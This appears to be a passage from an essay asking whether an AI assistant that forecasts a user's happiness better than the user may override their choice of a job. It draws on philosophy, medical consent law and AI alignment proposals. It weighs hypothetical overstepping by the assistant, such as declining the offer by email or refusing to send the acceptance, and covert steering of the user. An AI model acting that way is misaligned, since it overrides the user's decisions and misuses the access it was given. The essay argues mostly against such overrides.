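The researchers also asked 482 people about a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early, described as a way to help with self-control. If they chose the penalty themselves, 44.0% thought it would make them better off, but only 19.3% thought so if the government imposed it. The main difference was that people expected to feel much more anger and irritation about an imposed penalty. A separate survey found a similar pattern for regular reminders to plan one's finances, health or career.

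Overriding the user's job choice seems closer to the penalty than to the game. The computer relieved people of guilt about a partner, whereas the assistant would interfere with the user's own plans. Still, people were forecasting their own anger and may have overestimated it. They were also imagining a government, and might feel differently about an assistant they had chosen and could switch off.

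Unlike Nozick, Bernheim and colleagues assume that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a moral right to decide for oneself, which makes it harder for a defender of overriding to dismiss. An assistant that cared only about the user's feelings would still have to consider how the user would feel about being overridden. It would also have to consider more than happiness and satisfaction, because in the experiment guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped predict people's choices even after the researchers controlled for those two.

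### Telling errors from values

A user may choose an option that an AI assistant predicts will make them less happy than another would. The user may be wrong about what will make them happy, or they may want something else more than happiness, and the assistant cannot tell which from the choice alone.

Suppose that 100 users each choose between two options, and that the assistant forecasts their satisfaction perfectly. Ten users choose the less satisfying option by mistake. That number is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often forecasting errors reverse real choices. Another 17 users choose it knowingly, if we take the gap in the 2012 survey at face value. The assistant's forecasts then conflict with 27 choices, of which only 10, or 37%, are mistakes. Overriding all 27 would correct those 10 mistakes but frustrate the 17 users who chose knowingly.

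In general, if errors reverse a share *e* of choices and other values reverse a share *v*, the share of conflicts that are errors is

*e* ÷ (*e* + *v*)

Better forecasts can't raise this figure, because the assistant's forecasts are already perfect. But the figure depends heavily on the choice and on who makes it. The table keeps the assumption that errors reverse 10% of choices and takes *v* from Benjamin and colleagues, counting only the people who went against their forecasts in the direction shown.

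| Choice | Reversed by other values | Share of conflicts that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| $140,000 job, national sample | 7% | 59% |
| $140,000 job, Denver patients | 12% | 45% |
| $140,000 job, Cornell students | 23% | 30% |
| Boring but useful internship, Cornell students | 35% | 22% |

All these shares would be higher if errors were more common than 10%, or if some of the apparent values were really lay rationalism or an effect of the survey. But the two groups probably overlap. A user might overestimate how much they will enjoy the money and also need it for a parent's care. Correcting their forecast wouldn't change their choice, so an override wouldn't give them what they really wanted. If 4 of the 10 mistaken users were like this, only 6 of the remaining 23 conflicts (26%) would be errors that changed a choice.

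Before an assistant reveals its own forecast, it can ask the user which job they think will make them happier. The answer is much better evidence than clues in the user's messages, such as a worried exchange about care-home fees. In the example, the 17 who are choosing for other reasons would name the job they are turning down, and the 10 who are mistaken would name the one they are taking. The assistant has nothing to correct for the 17, because they already agree with its forecast.

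It can then ask the second group whether they would still take the job if it turned out to make them less happy. Those who say yes also have other reasons for taking it. Those who say no want whichever job will make them happier, so premise 4 is true of them.

People's answers won't always be reliable. A fifth of the Cornell students admitted trying to make their choices and forecasts consistent, and a user who likes being rich may prefer to give their family as the reason. If the user is asleep when the offer is about to expire, the assistant can't ask and would have to rely on odds like those in the table. In three of the four rows, the conflict is more likely to reflect the user's values than an error.

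Once the assistant has asked, it can show its forecast and the evidence behind it to the users who want the happier job. Some will change their minds, and the assistant can then do as they ask. Others will see the same evidence and still believe the $140,000 job will make them happier. Only this last group really disagrees with the assistant about the forecast.

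## From a better forecast to the authority to override

Suppose a user wants whichever job will make them happier, has seen the assistant's forecast and the evidence behind it, and still tells the assistant to accept the $140,000 offer. Suppose also that the forecast is right. The first four premises hold for this user, so the case for the assistant declining the offer anyway depends on premise 5, that whoever knows a preference rests on a forecasting error may set it aside.

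### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. If he asks you to mix him a drink from it, refusing goes against his request but still serves him, since he wants the liquid only because he thinks it is gin.

A defender of premise 5 can say the same about the $140,000 job. The user wants it only because they falsely believe it will make them happier. If respecting the man with the petrol means acting on what he wants and ignoring what he wrongly believes, the user deserves the same treatment.

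Even John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might not collapse, Mill thought one should only warn the man and let him decide whether to risk it.

The job is more like the dangerous bridge than the petrol. The man with the petrol would withdraw his request as soon as he smelled it, whereas the user has looked at the evidence and still wants the job. Petrol also gives the man nothing he wanted, but the job does pay $140,000 and will probably bring the user some happiness. The user has misjudged how much happiness, and the true difference may be half a point on a seven-point scale.

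Some errors about feelings do resemble the petrol case. Someone might tell an assistant to book a three-week cruise, forgetting that they get violently seasick. An assistant that reminded them before paying would be doing what they wanted. The reminder works because they already know how seasickness feels and don't have to take the assistant's word for it.

### What a better-informed user would want

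The philosopher Peter Railton developed a more general way to identify mistaken wants. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account that is why they are good for him.

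This standard is less alien to Lonnie than a doctor's or a government's, because Lonnie-Plus starts from Lonnie's own character and tastes. Lonnie-Plus also has to consider Lonnie as he actually is, so he might well want Lonnie to buy a guidebook that Lonnie-Plus himself doesn't need.

A fully informed version of the user would know how every month in both jobs would feel, what the colleagues were like, what the salary would pay for and where each job would lead. If this person would want the user to take the $80,000 job, the instruction to take the other one is a mistake by the user's own standard.

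An assistant that forecasts one feeling better than the user does is still far from knowing what the user would want if they knew everything. Suppose the $140,000 job's extra pay would add 4 points to the user's happiness and its short nights would take away 3, making the job better by 1. The user expects +7 and −6, which exaggerates both effects but still gives the right answer. An assistant that knew only the true value of the pay would correct the 7 to 4, leave the 6 alone and conclude that the job was worse by 2. Correcting one error can therefore move a person further from what they would want if fully informed.

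Full information might also change what someone wants. The user says they want the happier job, but if they could vividly imagine their parent in a better care home, they might care less about half a point of happiness. The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) raised a deeper worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Someone who knew what every possible life was like might be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why their preferences should determine what is good for the actual person.

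AI researchers have considered building systems that try to infer and satisfy people's informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they learned more or thought harder. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the assumption that AI should simply match people's preferences, and they regard informed preferences as only a partial improvement. People also change through drift, deliberate effort or transforming experiences, and the paper points out that their new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones.

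Railton's account is also about what is good for Lonnie. It doesn't settle who may take the milk out of his hand.

### Who gets to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. For example, a grandmaster who sees that an amateur is about to lose their queen isn't entitled to move the piece for them, and a dentist who knows more than you do about your teeth isn't entitled to remove the biscuits from your kitchen.

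A defender of premise 5 can answer that nobody needs special authority to grab a man on a collapsing bridge. That is true, but the rescuer assumes the man would agree if there were time to ask, whereas the user has had time and has not agreed. The assistant also differs from a passer-by because it can decline the job only through the email access the user gave it to carry out their decisions. Using that access to reverse a decision would breach the user's trust, even if it was for their good.

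Another objection is that the AI can tell the person its forecast instead of overriding them. You don't need to hide the petrol from the man who wants gin, because you can tell him what it is. A defender of overriding will reply that people often disregard good evidence about their future feelings, as the speed daters in Gilbert's study wanted to.

Telling someone the truth doesn't always end one's responsibility. If the man sniffed the petrol and still insisted that it was gin, most people would refuse to pour it, because they would be certain it was petrol and he might die. Being fairly sure that he would enjoy another wine slightly more wouldn't justify refusing to pour the one he chose. How far the assistant may go after telling the user what it thinks therefore depends on how sure it is and how much is at stake.

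Some people would say they are entitled to make their own mistakes. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging their life is best partly because it is their own. The philosopher Sarah Conly rejects this in *Against Autonomy* (2012), which defends laws that stop people from harming themselves. She argues that psychologists have shown how badly people choose the means to their ends, and that hardly anyone wants to fail to reach those ends. A smoker with lung cancer takes little comfort in having chosen freely. In her view, treating people according to their actual abilities does not insult them, and a ban on cigarettes is better than a warning that many smokers will ignore.

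People can value making a decision themselves while knowing that they will sometimes get it wrong, even though Conly is right that few people value a mistake for its own sake. A parent can let a teenager cook dinner without wanting the rice to burn. An override takes the decision away whether or not the user was about to make a mistake, and the user also loses a chance to learn from the result.

Conly's own conditions would also rule out most overrides by an assistant. She supports coercion only if the activity actually conflicts with people's long-term ends, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available. Smoking is a good candidate because almost every smoker wants to stay alive. People want such different things from work that taking a job that leaves six hours for sleep is a poor candidate. Her proposals also concern public laws, which legislators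 debate and can repeal, whereas an assistant can decline someone's job offer overnight before anyone has a chance to debate or reverse the decision.

### Patients who refuse treatment

The closest precedent is in medicine, where patients sometimes refuse treatment because they expect life afterwards to be more miserable than it would be. The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern and the physician Robert Arnold drew attention to this problem in *Affective Forecasting: An Unrecognized Challenge in Making Serious Health Decisions* (2008). They write that patients can go wrong through focalism, immune neglect, or a failure to foresee that illness may change what they value. A keen runner who loses a leg, for instance, may come to care much more about music.

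Halpern and Arnold noted that nobody had directly studied how accurately patients foresee their future well-being or how their forecasts affect their decisions, so they had to rely on research from outside medicine. They wanted clinicians to recognize forecasting errors and help patients notice and correct them, which leaves the decision with the patient.

A court case shows how hard it can be to recognize such an error. Kitzinger and Martin (2021) describe a hearing about a woman, known as ZA, whose doctors recommended an amputation. It was uncertain whether she could return home afterwards, or whether she would be able and willing to use a wheelchair. She said, "I don't want to be in a wheelchair. I'm not that person."

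This could be a failure to foresee adaptation, since many people who said the same have later lived contentedly in wheelchairs. It could also be a statement about who she wanted to be, in which case a forecast of her mood would not address it. If ZA had the mental capacity to decide, the court did not have to determine which it was. Kitzinger and Martin explain that competent adults may refuse treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or none, even if they will die as a result.

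In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the Court of Protection judge said that a capable adult's right to refuse treatment is absolute in English law and that the patient doesn't have to justify the decision to anyone. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors may not conclude that someone lacks capacity merely because they made an unwise decision. Coggon and Kong argue in *From Best Interests to Better Interests?* that this principle can't be reconciled with the Act's requirement that decisions for people who lack capacity serve their best interests.

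People therefore don't lose the right to refuse just because they wrongly forecast their feelings. Immune neglect is so common that if it counted as incapacity, very few people could refuse anything. University Hospital Southampton's *Determining incapacity* reports a judge's warning about a related danger, that doctors will consider patients capable when they follow medical advice and incapable when they don't. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated the user's choice of the $140,000 job as proof that they could not judge the two offers.

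The law allows others to decide for patients who lack capacity, but the patients' wishes still count. Mr B, who had a severe mental illness, refused to have his infected foot amputated. The judge found that Mr B lacked capacity but still declined to authorize the operation. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity is not an off switch* reports that the judge held it would be wrong in principle to apply "any automatic discount" to the views of someone with a mental disability. Such views may deserve little weight or a great deal. Even discounting a preference, a much milder step than overriding it, therefore needs a reason specific to the person.

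Courts seem to ask more of adolescents than of adults. In the leading English cases, young people who wanted to refuse life-prolonging treatment had to understand what the options would feel like. A defender of premise 5 could cite these cases as evidence that the law takes poor forecasts of feelings seriously, but they concern minors, over whom adults already have authority. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) discusses using AI to predict what a child's future self would think of a treatment. It suggests that doctors should also consider how the child will react to being overruled, since a child who keeps fighting the treatment is in a different position from one who comes to accept it.

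Doctors may try to persuade a capable patient, and some ethicists want them to do so more. Swindell, McGuire and Scott Halpern describe a woman with lung cancer who may refuse surgery because she believes it would spread the disease. Her error is factual, like the man's error about the petrol. They argue that doctors should often use their knowledge of patients' biases to "rebias" them towards health or other long-term goals. An assistant could do this by starting every comparison of the jobs with sleep, so that focalism favoured the $80,000 offer. The user would still decide, but might never notice that the assistant had steered them.

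Medicine also distinguishes between refusing to take part and acting without consent. A patient can refuse an operation but can't make a surgeon perform one that the surgeon considers harmful. An assistant that won't send the acceptance is like the reluctant surgeon, while one that declines the offer is like a surgeon who operates on a patient who said no. But this analogy makes the assistant's refusal look more justified than it is. Surgeons must answer for their professional judgment when they operate, and sending an email about a job requires no such judgment, so an assistant that refuses is more like a receptionist who won't post a patient's letter.

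### What moves people who decide for others

Premise 5 would be safer if people who decide for others reliably did so for the others' sake. In *Affective paternalism*, Dolan, Krekel and Swanke studied what motivates such decisions, using an online survey experiment in December 2020, between two periods of heavy Covid-19 restrictions in Britain. Participants imagined a new pandemic with two years of similar restrictions. They could spare their community the restrictions by prescribing a pill, but the pill might kill some of the people who took it. They chose how high a risk of death they would accept, from 0.1% to 50%, for themselves and for young, middle-aged and elderly people, and gave their main reason for each choice.

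| Main reason | Share of the 164 participants |
|---|---|
| It is what I would choose for myself | 41% |
| I feel least uneasy choosing this | 28% |
| It is what they should choose | 18% |
| It is what they would choose | 7% |

The second row is what Dolan and colleagues call affective paternalism, in which the decision-maker's feelings influence what happens to everyone else. Participants who went by their own unease accepted less risk for young and middle-aged people than participants who went by what the group would choose, by about one and a half steps on a nine-step scale.

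That comparison is weak because so few participants gave the last reason, and people who feel uneasy may differ from others in ways that also make them cautious. The participants were also members of the public making imaginary decisions, and caution may be right when people could die. Only about one in fourteen participants said their main aim was to do what the people affected would have chosen, which is more striking than the comparison.

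An assistant may have no unease to relieve, but its developers do. A company that expects bad publicity if a user burns out, and none if a user misses a higher salary, has a reason to make its assistant favour sleep over higher pay, and it could sincerely believe that this is best for the user.

*How Affective Science Can Inform Behavioral Public Policy* uses "affective paternalism" in a different and more benign sense, to mean helping people use their emotions when making a decision. Cancer patients often react strongly to the risk of dying but hardly at all to differences in survival rates between treatments. A doctor who helps them feel those differences, or face information they would rather avoid, helps them choose.

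### A rule for overriding

The arguments so far suggest that an override depends on how likely the user is to be wrong and on what each kind of error would cost. One can write this as a rule. Override a preference only if

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the preference is an error, *G* is what the user gains from the override if it is, and *L* is what they lose if it isn't. The last term, *c*, is the cost of being overruled, such as anger and lost trust, which the user pays in either case. *G* and *L* have to include everything the user cares about, because measuring them only in happiness would assume that premise 4 was true. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of error that could justify an override:

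*q* > (*L* + *c*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are both 10 and *c* is 2, the assistant must be more than 60% sure that the user is mistaken. If *c* is greater than *G*, the threshold is above 100%, so no forecast could justify an override.

The table applies the rule to several cases. The values of *G*, *L* and *c* are invented, but the chances of 0.37 and 0.61 come from the earlier examples of an assistant with perfect forecasts and one that was right somewhat more often than its user.

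| Case | *q* | *G* | *L* | *c* | *qG* | (1 − *q*)*L* + *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not asked for the user's reasons | 0.37 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| The user wants the happier job but disputes the forecast | 0.61 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| The same user could easily leave the job after three months | 0.61 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| The same user could get the declined offer back | 0.61 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
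| The drink is petrol | 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 99 | 2.0 |

Only the second and last cases pass. In the second, the user cares only about happiness and the assistant is clearly the better forecaster, yet the override passes by just 0.2. If *c* were 3 instead of 2, the override would fail. The user has also seen the assistant's evidence and rejected it, perhaps because they have information the assistant lacks, in which case *q* is lower than 0.61.

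In the third case, the user can correct their own mistake. If they could resign after three months and find another $80,000 job, an override would spare them only about three bad months out of 36, so *G* falls from 10 to about 1. Even an assistant certain of its forecast should then let them try the job.

The fourth case makes the override reversible. A user who was right can recover the offer with some trouble, so *L* falls to 1. But a user who was wrong can recover it too, and probably will, having just rejected the forecast. If four in five mistaken users do, the average gain *G* falls from 10 to 2 and the override fails. If only two in five do, *G* is 6 and the override passes, at 3.7 against 2.4. Reversible overrides therefore make most sense for impulsive decisions that people would drop after a day's thought. For these, the assistant could also suggest waiting a day, and if the user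 agreed, there would be no harm from being overruled.

An override that passes the test must also do better than any milder act. In the earlier example, 27 users made choices that conflicted with a perfect forecast, 10 of them by mistake and 17 for other reasons. With the values in the first row, overriding all 27 would gain 100 points for the mistaken users, lose 170 for the others and lose another 54 from users being overruled, for a total of −124. If the assistant instead told all 27 what it expects, each would lose 0.1 points in time and attention. If half of the mistaken users then changed their minds, the gain would be 50 points and the loss 2.7, for a total of 47.3. The other 17 would lose nothing more, because they already knew they would be less happy.

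If the user is asleep and the offer expires in an hour, the assistant could ask the employer for more time, provided the user has allowed it to make such requests. Otherwise the first row of the table applies, and the assistant should accept the job as instructed.

In practice, an assistant would have only estimates of these quantities. If it overrode users whenever its estimate of *qG* was high, it would act most often in cases where it had overestimated. The harm from overruling a user also extends beyond one decision. A user who knows that the assistant may act against them might stop telling it how they sleep, which would make its next forecast worse.

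Some people will reject the rule because it lets a large enough gain outweigh the user's right to decide. On their view, even a large gain can't justify declining the job, just as a large benefit to Mr B would not have allowed doctors to operate if he had been capable of refusing. They can still accept the rule as a minimum condition, since an override that fails it would not even be good for the user.

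### Proposals for AI assistants

Researchers who want AI to do more for people's long-term well-being mostly propose much less than overriding people's preferences. *Position* proposes that companies offer at least one widely available mode that serves long-term well-being and that users would have to switch on. Users could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that does as it is told, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach might question the $140,000 job, but it would have to briefly give reasons based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

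*Position* answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the mode, know what it is for and can leave it. A user who never opens the settings, however, has not really chosen anything. *Position* concedes that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and calls for companies to audit those too.

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, users authorize a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher goals. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces those goals. People who want an assistant that just follows instructions could have one.

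A user's earlier consent can justify more than a forecast can. Suppose the user tells the assistant in January never to let them take another job with short nights, and in June tells it to accept the $140,000 offer. If the assistant doesn't accept, it is following the user's earlier instruction over the later one, as Ulysses' sailors did when they kept him tied to the mast. But the June instruction may reflect something the user has learned since January. Under the proposal in *Position*, the assistant would follow the June instruction, because users can always overrule the mode they chose. It could still remind them of what they said in January.

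In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) discuss what happens when people use an assistant for so long that it feels like a relationship. They ask whether it should satisfy users' present wishes or challenge them for their long-term benefit. They suggest it could support change with relevant information and sound arguments if the user wants this, and could sometimes add friction so that people don't lose skills by relying on it. But they warn that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and that an assistant may shape the preferences it is supposed to serve. So a user who gives in to a trusted assistant's third message about sleep may not have been persuaded by the evidence.

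Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often have a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act loyally and in their client's best interests. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that the companies that design and deploy conversational AI should owe its users the same duty. An assistant that met this standard would disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and put the user's interests ahead of keeping them engaged. It might also refuse some requests, such as one for advice on self-harm.

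A duty to serve someone's best interests could easily become a justification for overruling them, and Erickson takes this objection seriously. If a user asks for tips on vaping, the assistant should be able to provide them with a warning. Whether it should refuse other requests may depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. Short nights are a chronic and fairly mild harm that falls mainly on the user, so the job with short nights is close to the vaping case. The duty of loyalty is more useful here. It would forbid an assistant from recommending the $80,000 job in return for payment from the employer.

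Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, which would not assume it knows a person's values for certain and would recognize that some choices are hard because neither option is clearly better. In those cases, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends helping the person make an informed decision while staying agnostic about which option is best. The assistant may put a person's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and so has some room to resist an instruction, but it should not try to optimize their life. A later paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), shares the criticism of preference-based training and adds that such training relies on a snapshot of preferences that doesn't update as users change. An assistant that overrode people based on old data could be defending values they had given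 up.

The companies' documents also favour letting the user decide. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that being helpful includes respecting people's autonomy and "their right to make decisions within their own purview", and caring about their well-being, "including their long-term well-being". When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the company's models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals and to leave the decision to the user. An assistant that followed either document would tell the user it expected them to be less happy in the $140,000 job, and then accept the offer.
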